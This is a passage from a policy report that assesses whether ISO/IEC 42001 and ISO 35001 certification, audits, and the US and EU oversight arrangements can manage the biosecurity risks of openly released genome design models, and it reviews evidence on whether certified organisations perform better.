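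| Staged release | Prior approval of work | Deployment and monitoring controls (A.6) | Little public record | Mostly reasoning |

The matches in the ISO 35001 column are analogies, since that standard doesn't apply to a developer without biological materials. A developer could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with none of the four safeguards if its risk assessment supported that choice. Many developers probably haven't adopted even one, since very few of the tools in the survey cited earlier had any safeguards.

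### Correcting a model that nobody can recall

The plan-do-check-act cycle works only if an organisation can notice a failed control and change it. Garbuglia and colleagues describe how ISO 35001 draws attention to "weak signals", such as repeated minor equipment faults that may come before a major failure. For example, a laboratory whose freezer alarm fails twice in a month can replace the alarm before anything in the freezer thaws.

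A hosted model allows the same kind of correction. If the company noticed that several users had found a way past its screening, it could improve the software that evening, and every later request would go through the new version. After it publishes the weights, it can't see when people running the model privately get past the screening, and a correction wouldn't reach their copies.

Laboratories also cause harm that they can't undo. Garbuglia and colleagues link a 2019 outbreak of *Brucella* bacteria in Lanzhou, China, to expired disinfectant, and report 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020. No corrective action could have recovered the bacteria, but a management system can still be worthwhile because fresh disinfectant would prevent another release from the same source. Published model weights, however, remain a source of risk even after the company corrects its procedures, because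 a new user could start using them years later.

The best defence of PDCA is that the company can run the whole cycle before release. It could plan to exclude human viruses from the training data, train the model, and have virologists check whether it could still write plausible human viral sequences. If it could, the company would also remove related animal viruses, retrain the model and repeat the test. Nobody outside the company would have the weights during this time. Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 supports such a check, since moving from a private model to a public one should count as a significant change.

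In a staged release, the company could run the model on its own servers for three months, let 50 vetted researchers use it and study what they asked for. Some would probably try things the company's testers hadn't considered. The company could also apply what it learned to its next model, even if it had already published the first.

This reply is partly persuasive. A developer that worked this way would be much safer than one that tested once in the week before publication, but neither standard specifies how many rounds of testing are enough or which result should stop a release. Testing before release also can't cover tools that don't exist yet, such as next year's AI agents.

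Releasing a safer model offers limited protection because the earlier model's files don't wear out and get replaced, as dangerous manufactured products can. Somebody who wanted a capability that the company had removed from its second model would use the first. Meanwhile, the company could have found the cause of its mistake, changed its release procedure and shown an auditor that the new procedure worked.

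## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Suppose the 40-person company has removed human viruses from its training data and retested its model, but its virologists still think someone could misuse it. Under both standards, the company decides whether to publish the model anyway and sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

### Acceptance under ISO/IEC 42001

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to get approval from "designated management" for its risk treatment plan and for accepting the residual risks. The organisation chooses these managers. ISO/IEC defines "top management" and "governing body" (a board of directors, for example), but this clause mentions neither. A company could therefore designate its head of research to accept the risk of an epidemic without asking the board.

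The managers apply risk criteria that the company has written. A note to clause 6.1.1 refers companies writing these criteria to guidance on how much risk an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". That wording suits a bank lending its own money better than it suits the developer of a genome model, because most of the harm from misuse of the model would fall on people outside the company.

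If the manager accepted a risk that is unacceptable under those criteria, an auditor would have good grounds to report a nonconformity, but not to criticize the criteria themselves as too lenient.

The public might never learn what the manager accepted, because the clause requires informing interested parties about the controls but not about the residual risks. A funder that wants to know the level of risk and who accepted it should ask for both in the grant agreement.

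### Acceptance under ISO 35001

ISO 35001 also leaves the limit to the organisation. In its introduction, ISO recommends periodic assessment against "risk criteria established by the organization". The 2011 agreement from which ISO developed the standard is more explicit about acceptance. (It is now only a guide to the standard's origins, since CEN withdrew it in October 2023.)

CEN's definition of a biorisk assessment includes deciding whether the biorisk is acceptable. CEN also defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so two laboratories with the same risk could reach opposite conclusions about whether they were safe. A note recommends that a laboratory define which levels of risk are acceptable, put its controls in place and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or needs further controls. CDC's *Biorisk Management*, a guide from the US public health agency, similarly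 has laboratories check their existing safety measures and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

CEN recommended that the biorisk management committee approve risk assessments, but it did not name one person who accepts the remaining risk. Committee approval and the advisor's power to stop work make the decision more independent of the people who want the work to go ahead than it is under ISO/IEC 42001.

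The committee's independence is still limited. It reports to senior management, and its members may include the scientific manager whose programme it reviews. CEN recommended considering conflicts of interest when assigning roles. ISO's 2026 guidance defines these conflicts broadly, including the interests of a team or department. If a model developer adopted that definition, the training team's wish to publish by June would count as a conflict even if nobody on the team would earn a bonus.

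A committee can also exist without a sound risk assessment to review. At the Armenian veterinary laboratory described earlier, consultants scored each part of the system before certification on a scale from 1 (meets the standard) to 3 (does not). Danelyan and Tumanyan report that the committee scored 1 and risk assessment scored 3. Such a committee could approve a proposal without knowing how much risk it was accepting.

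CEN allowed community representatives on the committee and suggested a liaison committee to keep local people informed. It did not require either measure or give the community a veto.

### No ceiling and no outside consent

Neither standard sets a maximum acceptable risk. ISO's 2026 guidance defines "acceptance criteria" only for the performance of components, systems and facilities, such as the air pressure in a containment room. The enhanced measures it describes for very high risks add protection but don't specify when a laboratory should abandon the work.

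Neither standard requires the organisation to obtain consent from a regulator, a funder or the people at risk, but a law or contract might. If the law required a permit to publish a genome model, a company that published without one would face objections from its auditor as well as the government.

### Two developers and one model

Suppose two developers assess the same genome model for the same event, in which a malicious user's pathogen harms 10,000 people. The figures in this example are invented. Expected harm is the probability of the event multiplied by the number of people harmed.

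| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest annual probability it accepts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm at that limit | 1 person a year | 0.01 people a year |
| Assessed annual probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm at the assessed probability | 0.1 people a year | 0.1 people a year |
| Decision | Release | Do not release |

Two developers could agree about the model, the event and its probability but set different limits on acceptable risk. One would release the model because the risk is ten times below its limit, and the other would withhold it because the risk is ten times above its limit. Both can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, since each has followed its own criteria. A laboratory under ISO 35001 could likewise reach either decision.

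The second developer could also raise its limit to 1 in 50,000 after seeing the first developer's model attract users. The assessed probability would then be below the limit, and the company could release a model that it had considered too dangerous a month earlier. Clause 6.1.1 requires the company to "establish and maintain" its criteria, which allows revision. An auditor could ask for a record of the change and check that it was consistent with the company's AI policy, but a policy that mentioned only "responsible innovation" would probably permit it.

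The assessed probability is also much less certain than it looks in the table. With no record of similar attacks, an assessor could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, the first developer would be at its limit. If it were 1 in 1,000,000, the second could have released the model and stayed within its own limit. A company that wanted to publish wouldn't need to change its criteria if it could find an assessor with a lower estimate.

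An annual limit also understates the risk from published weights, because the company can't withdraw them. A company that hosted its model could reconsider every year and switch it off. If the probability of an event from published weights stayed at 1 in 100,000 a year for 20 years, the chance of at least one event would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰, or about 1 in 5,000, and the expected number of people harmed would be two. The probability might fall as defences improved, or rise as other AI tools made the model easier to use.

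Finally, each developer judges only its own models. If 100 developers each released a model at the first developer's limit, and the risks were independent, the expected harm would be 100 people a year. The chance of at least one event would be about 1% a year, although each developer had accepted only 0.01%. The real total would probably be lower, because many of the models would give a malicious user much the same help. But neither standard makes anyone responsible for calculating the total or keeping it within a limit.

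### The people who bear the risk

The main objection to this arrangement is that the people who accept the risk benefit from the release, while others bear most of the harm. The company gets users, publications and perhaps its next grant, but a family in another country who had no say in the decision might get the disease.

The company's staff would bear very little of the danger. If the 10,000 victims were a random sample of eight billion people, the expected number of victims among the 40 employees would be 10,000 × 40 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 0.00005. The company would risk its reputation and might face lawsuits, which gives its managers some reason for caution. But they might expect that nobody would trace the pathogen to their model, and a small company can lose no more than it owns.

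Laboratories impose risks on outsiders too. *Worth the risk?* (Morris, 2024), an article on biorisk management in New Zealand, recounts the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in southern England. Investigators traced infections on eight farms to broken pipes at the nearby Pirbright Institute, where scientists were working with the same virus. The farmers had no say in how much risk the institute accepted. But the government knew where to send inspectors, and the institute could at least have identified and consulted its neighbours, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights can't identify everyone it puts at risk.

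Unlike these farmers, the technician who grows *Salmonella* knows about the hazard, is paid for the work and can ask for better equipment or leave. Her employer still has duties to her, but she has some choice about the risk. The objection is therefore much stronger for a published biological design model than for an ordinary laboratory procedure that mainly endangers staff.

### What the organisation knows and what the law can add

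Defenders of the standards have two replies. The first is that organisations know their own systems best, including what data they used, which tests they ran and where the model failed. An outside official working from a checklist could miss a danger that the company's engineers would notice, or block a harmless model because its name sounded alarming.

The company's knowledge of its model is a good reason to have it carry out much of the assessment, but a weaker reason to let it decide what risk is acceptable. Knowing how a model works helps an engineer estimate the probability of misuse, but not judge whether other people should have to live with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Outside virologists may also know more than the company about what somebody could do with the model's output.

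The second reply is that the standards leave room for the law to set limits. Morris argues that ISO 35001 can work alongside any country's rules because it has no prescriptive measures. New Zealand's biocontainment laboratories, for example, must meet national facility standards, and the Ministry for Primary Industries inspects them regularly. A laboratory there could use ISO 35001 to manage its risks while the government set the containment requirements.

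The same flexibility leaves a gap where there is little law. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a finding that 91.6% of countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment, have no guidelines on dual-use research of concern. Such research has results that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A country with no rules for these experiments is unlikely to have rules for models that might help design them. Even New Zealand's two main laws on biological agents date from the 1990s, and Morris suggests that they may need updating.

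A numerical limit on risk in the standards would not solve the problem by itself. If ISO/IEC set a limit of 1 in 1,000,000, a developer would only have to produce an estimate below it, and nobody could show that the estimate was wrong. A limit on what the model can do would be easier to test. Regulators could also let an outside body make part of the decision, as some governments have done for dangerous pathogen research.

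### Government review of high-risk research

The *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2024) sets out such a review. Researchers first check whether a proposed experiment falls into one of the policy's categories, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. A review body at their institution then assesses the risks and benefits and drafts a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency must approve this plan. Experiments that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential also need a review by the government department that would fund them.

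Under this arrangement, the laboratory still supplies most of the information, but it can't accept the residual risk on its own and go ahead with federal money. The funding agency may want the research to succeed, so it isn't completely independent, but it has less at stake than a scientist whose career depends on the experiment.

The policy's status has been unsettled since 2025. It was due to take effect on 6 May that year. A day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also told agencies that, until the new policy was ready, they must suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. A developer or funder that wants to rely on federal review in late 2026 should ask the agency concerned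 which rules it applies.

The 2024 policy would do little about the release of a biological design model in any case. Its mandatory review covered research with biological agents and toxins, but it only encouraged institutions to oversee computational research that might produce models capable of designing dangerous pathogens. The company could publish its model without approval, even though a federally funded laboratory could need approval to build a dangerous virus that the model had designed.

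The company's private funder could go further by making its grant conditional on an outside panel's consent to the release, and could set the panel's criteria itself. That condition would bind this company but not a competitor with a different funder.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union instead has a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Signatories must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

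The provider still sets its own acceptance criteria, but the code restricts how it does so. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, defined at least partly by what the model can do. For biology, a tier might begin when a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The provider must justify its tiers, leave a safety margin for uncertainty and explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must not release the model.

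Under these rules, both developers in the example would have to explain their limits to the EU's AI Office. A tenfold safety margin would leave the first developer with no room to spare, and the second could no longer raise its limit without giving the regulator a reason. But the code sets no common numerical limit, so the two could still reach different decisions.

The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the provider has searched and found no suitable evaluator. The evaluators supply evidence, but the provider decides whether to release the model. The AI Office receives a report on the model but does not have to approve the model before release. Under the AI Act, the Commission can later ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, but this would be much less useful once the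 weights were public.

Most biological design models fall outside these provisions. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a rough test of whether a model qualifies, which is that it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that generates DNA sequences probably fails the second part, even though its developers may call DNA a language.

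These models would also usually be too small for the "systemic risk" class. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data. Evo 2 therefore needed roughly 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁴, operations, which is less than a quarter of the threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but only if they are general-purpose.

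Somewhat oddly, a large chatbot that gives virology advice can come under the code's biological provisions, while a specialised model that writes viral genomes usually can't. Joining a genome model to a large language model might bring the combined model within the code. The 40-person company, whose genome model is separate, would not have to follow the code.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who makes the decision | Does it reach a purely computational genome developer? |
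|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer | Managers the developer designates | Yes, if the developer adopts the standard |
| ISO 35001 | The laboratory | The laboratory, with advice and review from its own committee | No |
| US policy of 2024 | The government | The funding agency, after review at the institution | No mandatory review; it encouraged institutional oversight |
| EU code of practice | The provider, under the code's rules | The provider, after external evaluation in most cases | Usually not |

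The company could still borrow from the code by writing its criteria as limits on what the model can do. For example, it might decide to withhold the weights if outside virologists can get the model to produce a plausible genome for a virus that infects humans. If the company put that rule in its ISO/IEC 42001 system, along with a promise not to weaken it without the funder's consent, an auditor could check whether the managers had kept to it. The funder would then have a say in the limit before the company knew whether its model would pass.

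## What does a certificate prove, and do certified organisations perform better?

A funder might rely on an auditor to check the 40-person company's limit on what its model can do. How reliable that check is depends on how auditors work and what they know about biology. It would also help the funder to know whether organisations that pass such audits cause less harm than those that never apply.

### From application to renewal

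Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), which sets requirements for anyone who audits and certifies management systems. The company would first apply to a certification body and propose a scope, such as the development and release of genome design models. The body checks that it has people competent to audit that scope, works out how many days the audit will take and agrees a contract. It can't also work as the company's consultant, because its auditors might then have to judge their own employer's advice.

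The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor mainly reviews documents to find out whether the company is ready for stage 2. The auditor would read the risk criteria, the impact assessment and the statement of applicability, and check that the company had planned its internal audit and management review. If the impact assessment were missing, the auditor would say so, and the company could write one before stage 2.

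In stage 2, the auditors visit the company to check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and look at records. They rarely have time to read every record, so they take a sample. Suppose the company has tested 30 versions of its model and skipped the second biologist's review for three of them. An auditor who picks five versions at random has about a 57% chance of missing all three, which is the chance that all three are among the 25 left out (25/30 × 24/29 × 23/28). ISO/IEC acknowledges that sampling can't guarantee full conformity.

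Auditors grade a nonconformity as *major* if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and as *minor* otherwise. Having no impact assessment would probably be major. One missing signature would be minor, though several minor nonconformities of the same kind can together count as a major one.

Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The company must first correct any major nonconformity, and the certification body must verify the correction. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough, so a newly certified company may still have minor faults.

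Certificates usually last three years. Auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the company needs a renewal audit to keep the certificate after the third year, as Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* explains for its own certificates. The certification body can also make a special visit after a complaint or a major change, and it can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

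This timetable suits a factory better than it suits the company. If the company received its certificate in October and published a new model in December, the auditors might not look at the release until the following autumn. They could then suspend the certificate, but the model's weights would already have been public for most of a year.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers every kind of management system, from food safety to road traffic. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds requirements for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It came out in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so early certificates predate it.

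A good part of ISO/IEC 42006 is about competence. Clause 7.1 separates generic from specific technical competence, with about three pages on the latter, and clause 7.2 covers how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Another clause covers external technical experts, whom a certification body can bring in when its auditors lack some knowledge. These experts advise the auditors but do not replace them.

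Annex A sets rules for audit time and is normative, so certifiers must follow it. Annex B adds nine pages of worked calculations. Without minimum audit times, a certifier that promised to finish in one day could undercut one that wanted five. Annex C contains a certificate template, but it is informative, so certifiers don't have to use it.

It is less clear whether an auditor of the genome company must know any biology. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, lists client and industry knowledge among the skills an AI audit needs, along with technical AI skills, auditing, ethics and law, and adds that one person is unlikely to have them all. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires audit teams to know the terms, practices and processes common in the client's business sector.

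That is far from requiring a virologist. A certifier could reasonably class the company as a software business and send auditors who know software. Such classes can be broad. IAS (2019), a US accreditation body, bases one certifier's scope on a European statistical classification of economic activities, and lists no sectors at all for information security. The classification has separate codes for computer programming and biotechnology research, and the company does some of both.

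Even the biotechnology code would be a weak safeguard. An auditor with ten years' experience of industrial enzyme makers would know the sector's vocabulary but might not recognise a poor test of whether a model can alter a virus. The thin hazard register discussed earlier could therefore pass an audit by a team that met the competence rules. Few companies ask for a harder audit, but the company could avoid this problem by asking the certifier to bring a virologist as a technical expert.

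### Who certifies laboratories to ISO 35001?

Certification to ISO 35001 exists but is rare. Morris reported in 2024 that Indonesia was the only country with ISO 35001 on its list of certifiable standards. Her source was a personal communication, and this may have changed since. She also found that few high-containment laboratories anywhere had sought certification.

MUTU International, an Indonesian provider, offers certification to SNI ISO 35001:2019, Indonesia's adoption of ISO 35001. It advertises "professional auditors" without explaining what biosafety qualifications they hold. ISO has apparently published no counterpart to ISO/IEC 42006 for biorisk, so a certifier has to work out what a biorisk auditor should know from the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. A laboratory could ask for the auditors' names and experience before signing a contract.

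The Armenian veterinary laboratory described earlier shows that a laboratory outside Indonesia can obtain a certificate. However, according to Morris, New Zealand's authorities would not have recognised a local laboratory's ISO 35001 certificate. She also cites the *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, which warned that a certificate's credibility might depend on the country that issued it and proposed that an international group of biosafety and biosecurity regulators take on the auditing.

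Another obstacle is the cost of buildings and equipment, according to Morris, who also mentions the commitment that certification demands from an organisation's leaders. Some Australian laboratories have adopted parts of the standard without seeking a certificate. Progress has also been slow because management systems based on risk assessment are still fairly new to laboratories, according to ISO's description of the 2026 guidance.

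A funder should also check which standard a "biosafety certificate" refers to. Bureau Veritas, a large certification body, sells its own biosafety certification for controlling infectious disease in ordinary workplaces. It covers physical barriers, working hours and protective equipment, so a company that has never handled a pathogen could hold it.

### How to read a scope statement

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is usually one or two pages long, and the scope statement is the part worth reading closely. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, is a fairly typical example.

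| Part of the certificate | Automation Anywhere's entry | What the genome company's funder should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Products | AI-based automation software, including its own models and models from other suppliers | The genome model, and its release as well as its training |
| Role | AI provider and AI user | A role that includes developing models |
| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | The same version that the company has shared |
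| Sites and teams | The San Jose headquarters, with named teams such as development and data science | The team that trains and tests the model |
| Dates | 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 | A certificate that was valid at the time of release |

The auditors examined the controls in the version of the statement of applicability that the certificate cites. If the company later removed a control and gave the funder a newer version, that version would not match the certificate. A-LIGN also states on the certificate that it does not imply certification of the company's products, processes or services.

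Certificates vary widely in scope. ServiceNow, another software company, limits its certificate to the management system behind its own AI features, in the roles of AI producer and AI provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, refers customers to its certificate for a list of covered services. A customer using an AWS service not on the list would gain nothing from the certificate.

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025. Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That claim is reasonable because a management-system audit examines such a framework, but it doesn't specify which models or teams the auditors looked at.

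Other public listings do not establish the current scope either. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes an ISO/IEC 42001 entry dated 21 October 2025, which describes the standard in general terms but gives no scope statement. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, so these products are probably in scope. The page does not show whether the scope also includes research models, the training of new models or tests for biological misuse. To find out, a funder would have to read the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center, and ask for the matching statement of applicability.

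The closest parallel to the 40-person company is IBM, which releases its Granite language models openly and states that its certificate applies to them. IBM's researchers have also published models trained on proteins and small molecules, but a certificate for Granite does not cover them.

### Certificates held by biological developers

As of October 2026, no developer of a biological design model appears to have announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for that model. One may exist, because companies don't have to publish their certificates. A developer with its own laboratory could also hold an ISO 35001 certificate, but few laboratories of any kind have one.

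The certificates that biological companies publish mostly cover matters other than AI management or biorisk. BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, has certificates for information security and personal data protection. Its research arm, BGI-Research, took part in the conference where a new genomic foundation model was presented, according to PR Newswire's *The Future of Life Sciences, Omics and AI Examined by Leading Global* (2025). Such certificates are important for protecting patients' genomes, but an information-security auditor has no reason to check whether a genome model can design a virus.

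Artificial Inc., whose laboratory software connects to NVIDIA's BioNeMo collection of biological models, also announced credentials for data security. Lumanity (2026) does hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it helps drug companies bring products to market and does not develop biological design models.

Crown Bioscience's *Certificate DE25/00000343* (2025) is for ISO 45001, so the auditors assessed how the company protects its workers. The scope could mislead a hurried reader because it mentions biological samples, laboratory services and "AI-advanced data analytics", which sound close to the subject of this report.

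Absence from a public list is only weak evidence that an organisation lacks a certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) covers eight enterprise products and three security and privacy audit programmes, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI could still hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and describe it elsewhere.

Companies that sell AI services to other businesses hold most of these ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, probably because their customers ask for them. A university group that gives its genome model away has few such customers. In this market, a certificate may therefore indicate what a company sells more than how careful it is.

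### Workplace injuries under OHSAS 18001

Researchers have studied certification most closely in workplace safety, where they can count injuries. OHSAS 18001 was a management-system standard for occupational health and safety, and ISO 45001 has replaced it. *The Future in Focus*, a presentation by the certification body LRQA, points out that certification to such a standard requires no particular level of safety performance.

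Certified workplaces could have lower injury rates for two reasons. Safer workplaces may be more likely to seek certificates (*selection*), or the management system may prevent injuries (*improvement*). Suppose certified factories have 6 injuries per 100 workers each year and uncertified ones have 10. If the certified factories had 7 before they applied, and the others had 10 throughout, selection accounts for three of the four injuries per 100 workers that separate the groups, and improvement accounts for one.

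Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, separated the two. They combined private records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data for individual US workplaces. They found selection, in that the workplaces that sought certificates had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

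To estimate improvement, the researchers used *propensity score matching*, which pairs each certified workplace with uncertified ones that looked about equally likely to seek a certificate. They then compared how injuries changed over time in each group (*difference-in-differences*). In the factory example, injuries fell from 7 to 6 in the certified group and stayed at 10 in the others, so the estimated effect is one fewer injury. With the real data, they estimated that certification reduced total injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

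These effects are substantial for a standard that sets no injury limit, and they are good evidence that management systems do more than produce paperwork. But matching can account only for differences that the researchers can observe. If a new factory manager replaced dangerous machines and also applied for a certificate, the effect of replacing the machines could appear in the study as an effect of the certificate.

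Under-reporting also weakens the injury data. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* names the US Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses as one source of the data. Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, told Congress that by official estimates this survey captures only 40% to 70% of workplace injuries. Under-reporting would distort the estimated percentage fall in injuries only if the reporting rate changed. If a factory had 100 injuries every year but the share recorded dropped from 60% to 48%, the data would show a 20% fall even though injuries had not fallen. The estimated fall could also be too small, since a company with a new management system may record injuries that it used to ignore.

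Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, examined 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. They measured "abnormal" performance, the difference between a company's actual performance and what would have been expected without the certificate. Safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profitability all improved. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that a fault in one place could spread quickly. This is mildly encouraging for other complex technologies, though the study covered only manufacturers.

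Smaller comparisons have been less favourable. Among six Iranian companies, three of them certified, only one certified company clearly improved, and injuries across the whole group were not reliably lower in certified years. Six companies are too few to overturn the American results, but certification may well be less effective in some places than in others.

### Evidence from ISO 9001

Levine and Toffel (2008), in *How the ISO 9001 Standard for Quality Management Systems Affects Employees*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business than similar companies that did not. Among the survivors, sales, employment, total payroll and average earnings grew faster at the adopters.

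Selection probably explains part of this, because a company that is about to fail seldom spends money on a certificate. Matching reduces this bias but does not remove it.

The safety results were weaker. In the version of the study published in 2010, injury rates fell slightly among adopters but total injury costs did not. A few serious injuries can cost as much as many minor ones, so a management system might prevent many minor injuries and leave the total cost unchanged. ISO 9001 is a quality standard, so a modest effect on safety doesn't count heavily against it. Still, the number of incidents can fall without a matching fall in the amount of harm, and for a genome model the amount of harm matters far more.

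### Auditors whose clients pay them

A company seeking certification chooses and pays its certifier, so a strict certifier may lose the client to a more lenient one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 treats this payment as a potential threat to impartiality that certifiers must manage, and ISO/IEC 42006 has its own clause on conflicts of interest.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested how much such payment matters. It ran for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants. Ordinarily, each plant hired its own auditor to measure its emissions. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to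 repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the ordinary system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Because the plants were assigned at random, selection cannot explain the result. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements.

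Gujarat's auditors worked amid a good deal of corruption, and an accredited certifier may have more to lose from a false report. Accreditation bodies also send assessors to watch some audits, which is a weak version of the repeat measurements. But a pollution reading is either right or wrong, and a second person can check it the next day. If an auditor accepts a company's view that misuse of its model is "unlikely", a second auditor might disagree without being able to show that the first was wrong. Leniency would then be harder to detect, and the first auditor might not notice their own.

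Government safety inspections in California are a useful comparison because the state pays the inspectors and selects some workplaces at random. According to ISHN's *Study*, a trade magazine article, Levine, Toffel and Johnson used this random selection to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% relative to the comparison group. The inspectors enforced specific safety rules and could issue fines, so the result supports inspection against fixed requirements but provides little evidence about audits of a company's own procedures.

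### Biorisk systems in laboratories

The evidence on biorisk management systems is much thinner. Morris summarises a 2021 study by Bowolaksono and colleagues, who assessed 11 university laboratories in Indonesia with a checklist of 202 items taken from the main clauses of ISO 35001. Performance evaluation was consistently the weakest area, mostly because the laboratories had not done internal audits.

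This result is discouraging for the "check" step of the PDCA cycle, but it concerns how fully the laboratories had put the standard into practice. The study did not compare infections in certified and uncertified laboratories, so it can't show whether fuller adoption prevents harm. The Armenian laboratory's scores have the same limitation because they recorded gaps before certification, not accidents afterwards.

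Comparing accidents at certified and uncertified laboratories would be difficult. The survey cited earlier found 309 laboratory infections and escapes over about two decades, or roughly 14 a year worldwide, though laboratories surely failed to report many others. With only a few certified laboratories, researchers might wait years for a single accident at one of them. Morris relies instead on the OHSAS 18001 study to argue that a safety management system can improve performance. That argument is fair for needle injuries and other routine accidents, since a laboratory is also a workplace.

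### From frequent injuries to rare misuse

The same argument is much weaker for a pathogen that somebody designs with a published model, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose researchers compare 100 certified factories with 100 others, and each uncertified factory has 10 injuries a year. If certification prevents 20% of injuries, the researchers can expect about 800 in the certified group and 1,000 in the other. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap, so one year of data would probably be enough to detect the effect.

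Now suppose that each uncertified developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of contributing to a catastrophe, and that certification again prevents 20% of these. After ten years, 100 uncertified developers would have caused an expected 0.1 catastrophes and 100 certified ones 0.08. There would be about an 84% chance of no catastrophe in either group, so the record would probably look the same whether certification was very effective or useless. Researchers would need about 180 catastrophes among the uncertified developers to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence, which would take 18,000 years.

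An organisation can also learn a lot from frequent injuries. A factory that changes a machine guard can see within months whether fewer people cut their hands. The developer of an open-weight model might get no clear sign of a failure before a catastrophe happens.

Reducing small accidents can even give an organisation false confidence that it is preventing large ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The independent panel that later reviewed BP's US refineries concluded that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so measures that prevent them may do nothing to prevent explosions. A developer could similarly reduce software faults and privacy complaints every year without learning anything about its model's ability to alter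 a virus.

Workplace accidents are also unintentional, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model can look for gaps where the developer forgot a safeguard. A system that prevents 20% of accidents might therefore prevent a much smaller share of deliberate attacks. It might also prevent a larger share, if the few people with harmful intent gave up easily, but there is no way to tell from the workplace studies.

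The injury studies are still relevant because they show that audits of procedures can change what happens in an organisation. A developer that has to name a responsible person and keep records may well discover a dangerous capability it would otherwise have missed. Researchers could test this without waiting for a catastrophe, by taking capabilities that outside virologists had already found in several models and checking whether certified developers had detected them before release more often than uncertified ones. At present, there are probably no certified developers to include in such a study.

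## What would have to change for certification to cover biological models?

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't suitable for supporting a safety law and asked for a new standard. Its reasons apply closely to biological design models, although the new standard does little for these models.

### Why Europe wanted a different standard

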